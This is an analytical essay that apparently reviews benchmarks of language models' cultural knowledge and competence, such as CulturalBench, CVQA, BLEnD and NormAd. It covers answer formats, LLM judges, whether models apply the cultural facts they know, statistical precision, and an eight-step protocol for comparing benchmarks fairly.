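Removing the question lowered scores much less in multiple choice. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 61 to 53 when it saw only the picture and the options, although the researchers had already revised questions that models often got right this way. In many cases, probably only one option matches the picture. The questions can still test cultural knowledge, because a model may need to know a Polish dish or painter to see which option matches. But any reasoning that the question requires contributes little to the score.

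### Written answers and exact wording

Written answers avoid most of these shortcuts, but the benchmark's designers have to decide which wordings to accept. PoVisLE compares each answer with a prepared list and requires correct Polish spelling. For the Warsaw Uprising, it accepts *powstanie warszawskie* and rejects *Powstanie Warszawskie*, because standard Polish writes the name in lowercase. A model that identifies the event but capitalises its name therefore scores zero, the same as a model that fails to identify it.

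Local terms cause a similar problem. Poles call the prefabricated concrete housing of the socialist era *wielka płyta*, literally "large panel". A more technical description can be just as correct but may not be on the list of accepted answers. The researchers reduced the problem by specifying the form of the answer in the question or by making such questions closed.

For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo life and asked each one both as multiple choice and as an open question requiring an explanation of two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist graded the explanations for a sample of 59 questions, which the models answered under three combinations of English and Igbo.

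On this sample, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time and explained it fully correctly 26.0% of the time. None of the other six models gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time. Guessing cannot explain a gap this large, since GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice score is still 83% after correcting for guessing.

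Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching, and some of the wrong answers in their own questions support this. One question is about a proverb on sharing things first within the extended family and then within the smaller household. One wrong answer is that everyone must get an equal individual share, regardless of family hierarchy, to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A model can reject that as an unlikely message for a traditional proverb without knowing what the proverb means.

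However, the grading may have been too harsh. In English, the linguist's main verdict on 93% of the explanations was that the model had made something up, even though several models picked the right option almost every time. The linguist also gave every explanation the same score for accuracy as for richness, so the second score adds no information. Only one person graded the explanations, so there is no way to know how many another Igbo speaker would have accepted.

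### Can a language model grade the answers?

Human grading is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade 1,238 explanations by the other seven models and compared its grades with the linguist's. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

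Agreement between Gemini, the judge, and the linguist (measured by kappa) was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, which Gemini marked much more generously. Kappa can be low because one grader gives nearly every answer the same mark, and here the linguist gave nearly all of them zero. But Gemini's own explanations were fully correct for only 26% of these questions, so it was not an ideal judge of others' answers.

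*JuICE* (2026) is a larger test of LLM judges. It uses 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice that language models wrote for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two local people and two LLM judges marked passages in each text that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. The researchers kept an error only if all the people who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

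They then asked ten models to find these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged were real errors. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged fewer passages. It found 36% of the errors, and 55% of its flags were correct.

These results may overstate how well the Gemini and GPT models perform, because earlier versions of them helped to find the errors. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The researchers do not claim to have found every error, so some of the judges' "false alarms" may be real errors.

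The judges were better at spotting language mistakes and false facts than details that would merely strike a local reader as odd. In one story, a character in Bangladesh visits a coffee shop, though readers there would expect a roadside tea stall. Another presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Even the six best judges found only 19% to 31% of the cases where a text left out essential cultural context.

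The study also tried scoring in the style of CultureBank, where GPT-4 checks whether an answer contains one expected custom. This method can give full credit to an answer that is wrong about the food it describes. One text on Korean desserts claimed that modern bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. It was scored as a match for the custom that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but Korean annotators said that the black garlic desserts do not exist there.

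Adding definitions and examples of each type of error to the instructions for Gemma 4, an open model, raised its F1 score by only 0.01. It found 39% of the errors, up from 34%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 60% to 52%.

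## Whether knowing facts shows cultural competence

A model may know that Koreans use polite speech with strangers and still address a Korean stranger too casually. Knowing a fact about a culture is one ability, and acting well towards the people who belong to it is another. Most of the benchmarks compared so far test factual knowledge, but it is easy to read their scores as a measure of competence. The inference goes like this:

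1. The model answers factual questions about a culture correctly.
2. Cultural competence consists of knowing such facts.
3. So the model is culturally competent.

Guessing, language and answer format can all make a score a misleading measure of what a model knows. Even a model that had every fact right might not be culturally competent, since competence in people clearly isn't the same as knowing facts. Someone who has memorised a guidebook to Iran can be a terrible guest there, while a tactful visitor who knows very little can get by through watching and asking.

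### The case against trivia

AlKhamissi and colleagues, who sorted benchmarks into four framings of culture, also checked them for six recurring faults. These are their verdicts on three of the datasets compared here:

| Fault | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on platforms with mostly Western, urban users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treats countries as cultures | Yes | No | No |
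| Lets a few annotators stand for a whole group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduces moral judgement to survey-style answers | No | No | Yes |
| Assumes that members of a culture agree | No | No | Yes |
| Strips customs of their context | No | No | No |

Only some of these faults count against the idea that cultural competence consists of knowing facts. If the annotators are too few or too urban, researchers can collect better facts from more people. If a benchmark treats Nigeria as one culture, they can write separate questions about the Yoruba and the Hausa, which would still test recall. Missing context is a deeper problem, because a model can memorise a custom without learning when to follow it, which often depends on who is present and what has just happened.

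AlKhamissi and colleagues' verdicts are open to question. They don't fault CulturalBench for missing context, although its question about how Malaysians hand things over describes no situation. They also don't fault its treatment of countries or agreement, even though it labels questions by country or region and drops those on which fewer than four of five voters agree. They list NormAd among the datasets that take a majority vote as the truth, but its labels come from the rules in the Cultural Atlas. Their list of faults is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as a set of findings about particular datasets.

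AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that social scientists help lead each benchmark project from start to finish, and that members of the culture help design tests in which a model has to interact with someone and deal with competing norms. Nationality would be one layer among several, alongside others such as religion or migration history. Annotators could explain themselves and disagree, and the dataset would record their disputes. Designers would also combine all four framings. For the Singaporean tissue packet, they might record that some people resent the custom, then test whether a model can help a visitor who has sat down at a reserved table. These changes would take time and money, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether the resulting benchmarks would predict a model's behaviour any better.

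In *Culture is Everywhere* (2025), Oh, Cha and colleagues call the usual approach to cultural evaluation "trivia-centered" and argue that culture also affects tasks that nobody labels as cultural. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, but tests of email writing designed around English rarely check for one. A model may also begin its reply with a casual Korean version of "Good question!", which is grammatical but awkward. One Korean user wrote on a forum that they felt a bit offended when ChatGPT suddenly switched to informal speech. Replies like these could be awkward or offensive even if every fact in them were correct.

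Oh and colleagues want researchers to design tasks with the communities concerned and to study how people from different places talk to models. They also want researchers to score several aspects of an answer, such as politeness, instead of comparing it with one reference answer. They warn that an LLM judge's scores would reflect its own cultural assumptions. Suitable data are also scarce. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, 53.7% of the queries are in English.

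These examples show that factual tests leave something out. They don't show how often models make such mistakes, which takes measurement.

### What factual tests are good for

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that factual knowledge matters and that existing benchmarks help compare models. Local people can check the answers to factual tests, and a developer can run CulturalBench on every new model at little cost and compare the results with older ones. Repeating a test based on live conversations would mean paying people in dozens of countries each time, and their standards might shift between rounds.

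A model can hardly apply a fact it doesn't have. If it has never learned that leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation in Egypt, it won't warn a guest who is about to finish everything. Factual tests therefore work best as a filter, since failing one is more informative than passing it.

Factual benchmarks are imperfect even for screening out models that lack cultural competence, because a model can act well without knowing a custom. It can look the custom up, ask the user or suggest following the host's example. A cautious model with gaps in its knowledge may be a better adviser than one that knows more but never checks whether a custom applies.

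### Do models use what they know?

Ideally, a study would test the same fact both as a plain question and in a situation where it applies, with the two tasks about equally difficult, but few studies come close to this.

Shi and colleagues tested the same CultureBank descriptors in two ways. The direct test asks whether most people in a group would agree with a described behaviour, and the right answer is "yes" if the agreement level is above 0.5. The scenario test asks for advice and checks whether the answer contains the custom. These are the 2024 results:

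| Model | Direct test (macro-F1) | Scenario test (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 44.6 | 65.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 41.5 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.4 | 62.5 |

Macro-F1 gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, even when one is rare. The two columns use different measures, so only the order of the models is comparable. GPT-3.5 is first in the direct test and fifth in the scenario test. The two tests rank nine of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. Without GPT-3.5, they rank eight of the ten remaining pairs in the same order, so that model accounts for much of the disagreement.

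Shi and colleagues report that models often fail to recognise a custom they have already learned when it comes up in a scenario, and give generic advice instead. That may be true, but the direct test is a poor measure of what the models have learned. GPT-4 lost points partly because it answered cautiously when it was unclear how common a custom was. The labels are also very unbalanced. If 90% of the right answers were "yes", a model that always said "yes" would get a macro-F1 of 47, higher than four of the six models scored. On the scenario test, the models' scores are too close to distinguish them well.

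*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test both facts and situations. Seven small models averaged 76.7% on 100 factual questions about Iran and 55.4% on 53 questions about situations. In one situation, the model has to say why a mother forbids her sick son to eat melon, and the answer is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A model that lacks this fact will fail the question, so some of the 21-point gap is probably due to the situation questions requiring rarer knowledge.

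Their paired stories are more revealing. For each of 81 customs, one story shows somebody following it and another shows somebody breaking it. Qwen2-7B accepted 84% of the stories in which people followed the custom but rejected only 19% of the violations. Some models approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. A question that only asks what Iranians do when elders arrive could easily miss this tendency to approve of both. Extra training on Persian text did not help. Llama 3.1-8B rejected 73% of the violations, while Dorna2, a version adapted to Persian, rejected only 30%. Dorna2 accepted more of the correct behaviour (91%, up from 63%), but its average accuracy across both kinds of story fell from 68% to about 60%.

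#### Regional dishes in CulturalMenuBench

The largest gap appears in *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses 587 dishes from a Chinese recipe site, with photographs of the cooking steps and the finished dishes. Leading models scored 94% to 97% on four-option questions, such as which name or list of ingredients fits a picture. On questions about which of four Chinese regional cuisines a pictured dish belongs to, GPT-5.1 fell from 96.6% to 48.9%, and the best models reached only 56.1%.

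Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure to apply knowledge, because the number of options stayed the same. But the regional questions are hard for people too. Five annotators, most of them specialists in particular Chinese cuisines, averaged 61.2% on 100 of these questions, and their majority vote was right 69.0% of the time. The models' scores also varied widely by cuisine, averaging 78.4% on dishes from Sichuan, which are often red with chilli oil, and 18.8% on those from Anhui, which look less distinctive.

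A further experiment suggests that the models' main problem is with the pictures. Given only the name of the dish, three models scored 67% to 70%, about as good as the annotators' majority vote. Given only the picture, they scored 51% to 60%. The models apparently know where the dishes come from but have trouble recognizing them, a failure that CulturalBind also found. Their near-perfect scores on the standard questions don't rule this out, because choosing a dish's name from four options is much easier than naming it unaided. The lower scores with pictures therefore seem to be weak evidence of a failure to apply cultural knowledge.

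The evidence that models were guessing is also hard to follow. Zeng and colleagues found that only 10% to 22% of wrong answers named a closely related cuisine, and they say guessing would produce a rate of 18.1%. But they also say that at least one of the three wrong options came from a related cuisine where possible, so random mistakes should name a related cuisine about a third of the time.

#### Everyday tasks in CulturALL

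One sample question from CulturALL asks about flowers for a Chinese festival in late August. To answer it, a model has to identify the festival, recall what different flowers mean and combine the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search had the best score, 44.5%, in the 2025 tests by Lin and colleagues.

CulturALL's scores are low partly by design. If more than one of three models could answer a draft question, annotators tried to make it harder. They might replace Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or merge two questions into one. Lin and colleagues also removed every question that all 15 tested model settings got right. Rarer place names make the necessary facts harder to know and merged questions make them harder to use, but the final score doesn't separate these two difficulties. Gemini scored 37.9% without web search, so missing facts probably explain some of its mistakes.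 CulturALL has no plain factual versions of its questions, so its results don't show how many.

#### Verdicts and explanations in CURE

*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) tested whether models can explain their judgements. Ten models were given 1,000 items from each of four datasets, including NormAd and CultureBank. The models first gave only a verdict, such as whether a behaviour was acceptable, and then a verdict with an explanation. GPT-5 graded the explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. Those for NormAd scored 0.40 to 0.55 for covering the relevant rule. Those for SpecNorm, a new set about ethnic, religious and regional groups, scored 0.39 to 0.58 for addressing the group's norm.

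Vo and Koyejo conclude that tests of verdicts alone overestimate competence, but their results are mixed. The average macro-F1 of the models' verdicts was higher when they also had to explain their verdicts (0.74) than when they didn't (0.67), but plain accuracy was usually higher without explanations. The explanation scores measure something different from accuracy, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The share of correct verdicts that came with a wrong explanation would be more useful.

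The NormAd scores may also be low because about 30% of the stories are neutral, and a model has no way to determine which rule to mention for those. If the best model failed on all the neutral stories and the sample was typical, its score of 0.55 would correspond to 0.79 on the rest.

#### The same conversation, tested twice

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses a narrower test and gives the clearest evidence that models don't always use what they know. In its conversations, users reveal their country indirectly, for example by mentioning that they bought a thermometer from the French shop Fnac. They then ask about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. The researchers tested whether models could name the user's country and, separately, whether they answered in the units used there.

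With one clue, the models identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two they almost always did. They used the right units much less often. People who played the chatbot chose the right units in over 85% of cases, so the task is not unreasonably hard. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap for the larger ones, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted. The smaller models still lagged.

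An experiment in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar result. A model could pick the right meaning of a cultural term and then mistranslate it, but translations improved when models first wrote down the term and its meaning. In both studies, a better prompt removed much of the gap between what models knew and what they applied. Units are an easy case, though, because unlike most customs, they are nearly uniform within most countries.

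### A Japanese visitor in New York

Suppose a user writes to a model, "I'm visiting from Osaka and having dinner in Manhattan tonight. How much should I leave for the waiter?" The model replies that the visitor should leave nothing, because tipping is unusual and can cause embarrassment. This is true in Japan, and the model would get full marks on a question about tipping there. It may also answer correctly, if asked, that diners in New York usually leave around 20%. Its mistake was to apply the custom of the visitor's home country instead of the custom where the visitor is eating.

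Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, proposes that evaluations start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" The first question fits this case well because the visitor's background should affect only some parts of the answer. A person from Osaka may not know that waiters in New York depend on tips and may appreciate a conversion into yen, but the percentage is the same for everyone in the restaurant.

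There is no simple rule for when a model should adapt. Miao and colleagues wrote conversations that reward answers in the user's own units, which makes sense for temperatures. But a model that learned from them to always follow the user's background would give the wrong advice about the tip. One that always followed local custom would recommend roast pork to a visitor to Munich who had mentioned fasting for Ramadan.

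CultureBank's scoring rule could also miss the error. If the scenario came from the descriptor about tipping in Japan, the bad advice would score well because it contains the expected custom, while "Leave about 20%" would fail.

To find out what went wrong, one could ask the model separately about tipping in Japan, tipping in New York and where the dinner takes place. If it gets all three right and still advises against a tip, it has failed to apply the facts. A second scenario with a New Yorker eating in Osaka would expose a model that recommends a tip to everyone. The leading models of 2026 would probably pass both, because travel websites often cover these customs. Less documented places would make a harder test, but a wrong answer there is more likely to come from lacking the facts about the custom.

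## What a fair comparison would require

Chiu and colleagues compared CulturalBench with five other benchmarks by listing the best reported score on each. Since even o1 scored only 61.4% on CulturalBench, they conclude that it is much harder than the others.

| Benchmark | Best score listed (%) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| BertaQA, a trivia test | 91.7 | GPT-4 |
| NormAd | 87.6 | GPT-4 |
| BLEnD | 85.5 | GPT-4 |
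| CVQA | 75.4 | GPT-4o |
| FORK, a test about food customs | 74.7 | Average of several older BERT models |
| CulturalBench, strict version | 61.4 | o1 |

CulturalBench may well be harder than CVQA, but we can't tell from this table. Correcting for guessing lowers CVQA's score from 75.4% to 67% and CulturalBench's from 61.4% to 59%, which narrows the gap from 14 points to eight. NormAd, which has three possible labels, drops from 87.6% to 81%.

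The correction doesn't remove the other differences. GPT-4 scored 87.6% on the version of NormAd that supplies the rule of etiquette. When models saw only the country, the best scored at most 56%, or 34% after correction. By that figure, NormAd would be harder than CulturalBench.

The choice of version matters for CulturalBench too. GPT-4o is the only model with published scores in both papers. After correction, it scored 67% on CVQA, 85% on CulturalBench's multiple-choice version and 58% on the strict one. CVQA was therefore harder for GPT-4o than the multiple-choice version and easier than the strict one, assuming both teams used the same release.

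### Three comparisons and what they assume

Comparing two models on one benchmark requires the fewest assumptions. Both models have to answer the same questions under the same conditions, and the answers should not be in either model's training data. The difficulty of the questions matters little because it is the same for both models.

Comparing two countries within a benchmark assumes that their questions are equally hard, but Romero and colleagues warn that this is not always true of CVQA. The types of question also differ. The Bengali set from India, for example, has an unusually large number of "how" questions.

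A safer approach is to compare the gap between two models across countries. On the strict version of CulturalBench, o1 is six points ahead of GPT-4o on East Asia and six points behind on South America. Hard questions about South America would lower both models' scores, so they don't easily explain why o1 leads in one region and GPT-4o in the other. But if the models disagree on a quarter of the questions, chance could produce a difference of almost ten points between the two gaps. The observed difference of 12 points is suggestive at best, especially since it comes from two of 14 regions. It also doesn't show whether either model knows more about East Asia than about South America.

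Comparing one benchmark with another requires the most assumptions. The models, prompts, formats, topics and languages should match, and the scores need a common scale. Otherwise, a claim such as "CVQA is easier than CulturalBench" could be true for one model and format but false for another.

### How precise the scores are

Every benchmark is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is:

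margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Set of questions | Number | Score (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA, smallest country-language pair | 200 | 75 | ±6 |
| CVQA, all pairs | 10,374 | 75 | ±0.8 |
| BLEnD, short answers for one place | 500 | 60 | ±4 |
| CulturalBench, Nigeria | 34 | 60 | ±16 |
| CulturalBench, all places | 1,696 | 60 | ±2 |

The difference between two countries' scores is less precise than either score, because both contain sampling error. Two CVQA country-language pairs with 200 questions each would have to differ by more than eight points for the difference to be statistically significant, and two CulturalBench countries with 34 questions each by more than 23. Reliably measuring a five-point gap at scores around 60% would take about 740 questions per country. CVQA's 39 country-language pairs also allow 741 comparisons, so even if a model knew all the places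 equally well, about 37 differences would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

Differences between models are more precise, because only the questions on which the models disagree affect the result. On the strict version of CulturalBench, o1 leads GPT-4o by 0.9 points, or about 15 questions. If the two disagree on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error on the difference is about two points, so the benchmark doesn't establish which is better.

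#### Questions that share a picture or a writer

The formula assumes independent questions, but CVQA averages 1.98 questions per picture. For example, one question about the Indonesian flag-hoisting squad asks for its name and another asks for its main task. A model that recognises the squad will probably get both right, and one that doesn't may get both wrong, so the two answers provide less information than answers about two different pictures.

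To allow for this, one can multiply the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions per picture and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same picture. If ρ is 0.3, the margin for 200 questions grows from 6.0 to 6.8 points. If ρ is 1, meaning the answers about each picture are either all right or all wrong, it grows to 8.4 points, the margin for about 100 independent questions.

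The effect of sharing a writer could be larger. If two people each wrote 100 of the questions for a CVQA pair, and answers to questions by the same person had a correlation of just 0.02, the same formula would give a margin of about ten points. This larger margin applies if the score is meant to measure the model's knowledge of the country in general, since two other writers might have produced an easier or harder set. This problem affects CulturalBench much less because each person wrote so few questions. Nobody seems to have published these correlations for either dataset.

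Running a model several times does not solve the problem either. For *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions in 11 languages, 21 models each answered 1,064 questions five times. Repetition averages out much of the randomness in a model's replies, but the test still covers only 1,064 questions. At a score of 60%, the margin of error would stay at about three points however many times the test was repeated.

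### Do the benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Rankings are easier to compare than scores because they don't require a common scale. Two benchmarks that measure roughly the same ability should rank the same models in roughly the same order. No published study seems to have run several of the main cultural benchmarks on the same models and compared the rankings.

However, *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) happens to contain the necessary scores. Before looking for the parts of a model that matter most for cultural questions, it tested six unmodified open models on benchmarks including BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd.

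| Model | BLEnD, multiple choice (%) | CulturalBench, multiple choice (%) | NormAd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 78.3 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 | 81.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 70.5 | 47.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 | 71.7 | 55.3 |

BLEnD and CulturalBench have the same top four models, but in exactly the opposite order. The order of the other two models is also reversed. Kendall's τ is only 0.07 for these two benchmarks, compared with 0.20 for BLEnD and NormAd and 0.87 for CulturalBench and NormAd.

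Neither language nor the number of options can explain the disagreement, because both tests were in English with four options. Some of it is noise. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, for instance, are within half a point of each other on both tests. But Qwen3-14B scores 4.6 points higher than Gemma-3-27B on BLEnD and 4.4 points lower on CulturalBench, which is probably too much for sampling error alone to explain.

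The two tests were run under different conditions, though. Yamamoto and colleagues used only three of BLEnD's six topics: education, family, and holidays and leisure. They also wrote four versions of the instructions for CulturalBench but added none to BLEnD's questions, which already contain instructions. Gemma-3-27B does worse on BLEnD than the smaller Gemma-3 model, possibly because of how it handles that format.

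For comparison, *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each benchmark's average τ with the others in its field was between 0.52 and 0.79, and for most it was at least 0.7. The average for the three cultural benchmarks is 0.38.

This does not prove that cultural benchmarks agree less than others. Qian and colleagues tested models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. The six models in the table are much closer in size, and with only six, reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.13. The result justifies repeating the comparison with more models, but it is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

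A similar calculation may be possible for pictures. Nyandwi and colleagues tested vision-language models on both CVQA and ALM-bench, another cultural benchmark with pictures.

### A protocol for comparing benchmarks

A fair comparison needs eight steps. Researchers could take four of them now with the published questions: testing the same models, choosing shared countries and topics, matching items for cultural specificity, and stating how scores are weighted. With existing data, they could only partly test for measurement invariance and leakage. Creating common items and collecting proper human baselines would require new work.

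#### 1. Use the same models and prompts

A fair comparison would run every model on both benchmarks within a short period, with equivalent instructions. If either benchmark includes pictures, all the models must be able to accept them.

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because a provider can change a hosted model without announcing the change. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) therefore gives the query dates for each group of models. GPT-4o's answers, for example, date from 6 May 2026.

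Their study also shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Twelve models answered ten questions from international surveys of values, under 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. In 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question, the variation from rewording and repeated runs was larger than the typical difference between models.

Tone probably affects factual questions less, since the right hand is the correct answer in Malaysia however the question is phrased. Still, testing each benchmark with several prompt wordings would show whether a small lead holds across them.

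#### 2. Choose shared countries and topics

CVQA and CulturalBench share at least 16 countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and Spain. CVQA has at least 4,800 questions about these countries, across 24 country-language pairs. CulturalBench has about 40 questions for a typical country.

Two benchmarks can include the same country but cover different people. For example, CVQA covers Singapore only in Chinese, while the CulturalBench questions are about the country as a whole.

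CVQA and CulturalBench overlap less in topics than in countries. Both have categories for food, clothing, transport and festivals, and both cover sport and entertainment. But CVQA's categories for landmarks, brands, and plants and animals have no clear counterpart in CulturalBench. CulturalBench includes questions about punctuality, gifts, dating and workplaces, which are harder to photograph.

If half of CulturalBench's questions are on shared topics, about 20 remain per country. A score of 60% would then have a margin of error of 21 points, which is too imprecise to use for a single country. Pooling the 16 countries would give about 320 questions and reduce the margin to about five points.

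BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd are easier to match because they contain only text. Yamamoto and colleagues list eight countries that all three cover: China, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

#### 3. Match items for cultural specificity

Two questions about food in Japan can differ greatly in how specific they are to Japan. The Conceptual Cultural Index by Ohashi and Iyatomi is one way to measure this. It takes how common a practice is in the target country and subtracts its average commonness in other countries. The commonness ratings range from 0 to 1, and each is the average of three runs.

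The index depends on the comparison countries. For example, one CVQA question is about people in Indonesia washing before prayer. If the model rates this practice at 0.9 for Indonesia, and at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for Malaysia, Egypt and Japan, the index is 0.27. If the comparison countries are instead Brazil, Norway and Japan, each rated 0.1, the index is 0.8. A comparison of two benchmarks must therefore use the same comparison countries for both.

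Ohashi and Iyatomi also applied the index to existing Japanese tests, which shows how much specificity can affect a score. On a test of everyday moral judgements, 3,217 of the 3,992 items had an index of 0.1 or lower. Llama 3.1 got 83.6% of these right, but only 65.7% of the 102 items with an index between 0.8 and 0.9. The score of llm-jp 3.1, a model specialised in Japanese, fell only from 92.4% to 89.2%. Its lead over Llama was about nine points on the general items and 24 on the Japan-specific ones. Two benchmarks on Japan could easily give different results because one has more general questions.

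The evidence for the index is limited to Japan, and GPT-5 drafted the sentences used to validate it. The strongest of the five models tested did about as well when it rated specificity directly. Nobody seems to have applied the index to CVQA or CulturalBench. Applying it to CulturalBench would take little work, but CVQA would first need each item rewritten as a sentence that states what is in the picture. Local people should check a sample of the ratings for both datasets, because a model that knows little about a country will also misjudge what is common there.

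The matched sets should also be the same size, because the ranking from a smaller set would be noisier, and that noise could look like a real disagreement. To compare rankings on culture-specific and culture-agnostic questions, Thellmann and colleagues drew the same number of each, usually 741 per language from translated MMLU. One Danish test had only 31 culture-agnostic questions, so they left it out of their main interpretation.

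#### 4. Link the scales with common items

Matching topics and specificity doesn't make two sets of questions equally difficult. Educational testers often deal with this by putting some of the same items, called anchors, in both tests. They then use item response theory (IRT) to estimate the difficulty of every item, and use the anchors to measure how far apart the two tests' scales are.

Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.2 on CVQA's scale and 0.5 on CulturalBench's. Since they are the same items, the scales must differ by 0.7 units. Subtracting 0.7 from every CulturalBench difficulty puts both benchmarks on CVQA's scale.

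CVQA and CulturalBench share no questions that could serve as anchors, so somebody would have to write some. Each anchor has to be identical in both tests, including any pictures. Pairing a text question with a picture question about the same fact would not work, because models often do better on one than the other.

If researchers run every model on both benchmarks, they can use the models' scores to link the two, even if the benchmarks share no items. But this works only if both benchmarks measure the same ability. The top four models rank in reverse order on BLEnD and CulturalBench, which is a reason to check that first.

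#### 5. Test measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that an item works the same way for every group or language compared. An item fails this condition if it is harder in Swahili than models' generally weaker Swahili would explain.

Dhar and colleagues show how to test this. They gave 103 models the same Global-MMLU questions in seven languages. They used the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder than in English. The share of items that had changed ranged from 21% to 69% and was highest in Swahili. On a translated set of mathematics problems, the share averaged 48%. Across both datasets, a model's chance of answering a changed item correctly shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

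Dhar and colleagues also compared IRT models of different complexity. The simplest uses only difficulty, while others add how sharply an item separates strong from weak models and how often a weak model guesses correctly. They used each version to select half of the Global-MMLU questions in one language, then checked how well those questions ranked models in another. The correlation with the ranking from all the questions was 0.88 for the simplest version and 0.73 for the one with all three parameters. This is a problem for cultural benchmarks because the simplest version ignores chance levels, which differ between CVQA and the strict version of CulturalBench.

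Each CVQA question exists in two languages, so researchers could run this test on CVQA now if they had answers from enough vision-language models. CulturalBench would first need to be translated. The test also can't compare questions about Japan with questions about Peru, because they are different items.

Native speakers should review each item that fails the test before it is removed, and decide whether the cause is a bad translation or the culture itself. For example, an item about the name of an Ethiopian coffee pot may fail because the answer is an everyday word in Amharic, which makes the item easier in that language. Removing it would make the benchmark more comparable but less cultural.

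#### 6. Test people who did not set the answers

Chiu and colleagues report that people score 92.4% on CulturalBench, but they don't seem to describe a separate group that took the finished test. The figure may come from the annotators whose votes determined the answers.

The 92.4% figure could have come from the voters. Each question needed at least four of five votes, so the voters would agree with the accepted answers at least 80% of the time, counting only whether they ticked the right option. If 62% of the questions were unanimous and the rest had one dissenter, the average would be 92.4%. This does not prove that the voters were the source. If they were, the figure measures their agreement on questions that were selected for agreement, and another group of people from the same countries might score lower.

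CVQA has no human score. For both CVQA and CulturalBench, a fair comparison would need to recruit new people from each country and test them in the same format as the models. In the strict version of CulturalBench, they would see one option at a time. With 30 people for each of the 16 shared countries, the study would need 480 participants. It could then report how far a model trails local people in each country, which would partly correct for differences in difficulty.

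Even a good human baseline needs careful interpretation. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) scored people and ten models on how closely their answers matched an estimated consensus, and some models beat the people in some areas. According to the paper, a higher score means closer agreement with the majority pattern and should not count as better cultural knowledge. A member of a religious minority, for example, could know the country well and still score below a model on questions about holidays.

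#### 7. Check for leakage into training data

While people were writing CulturalBench, the platform's settings barred OpenAI from training on the data. The questions and answers for both CulturalBench and CVQA are now online, so the training data of models built after their release may include them.

The best check for leakage is to have people write new questions under the original instructions and keep them private. If all models do worse on the new set, the new questions are probably harder. If only recent models do worse, leakage is more likely, because a model trained before the benchmark was published can't have memorised its answers. The new set has to be large. With 200 old and 200 new questions and scores around 75%, only a drop of more than eight points could be distinguished from chance. Pooling ten countries would lower that threshold to about three points.

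CVQA also allows a test that takes less work. Annotators could take a second photograph of the same dish or building and leave the question unchanged. A model that can recognise the subject should do about as well with the new photograph, so a drop in accuracy could mean that it had memorised the published one.

#### 8. State the weights

How a benchmark weights its questions can change which model ranks first. On the strict version of CulturalBench, o1 leads GPT-4o by 61.4% to 60.5% if every question counts equally. If each of the 14 regions counts equally instead, GPT-4o leads by 62.0% to 60.6%.

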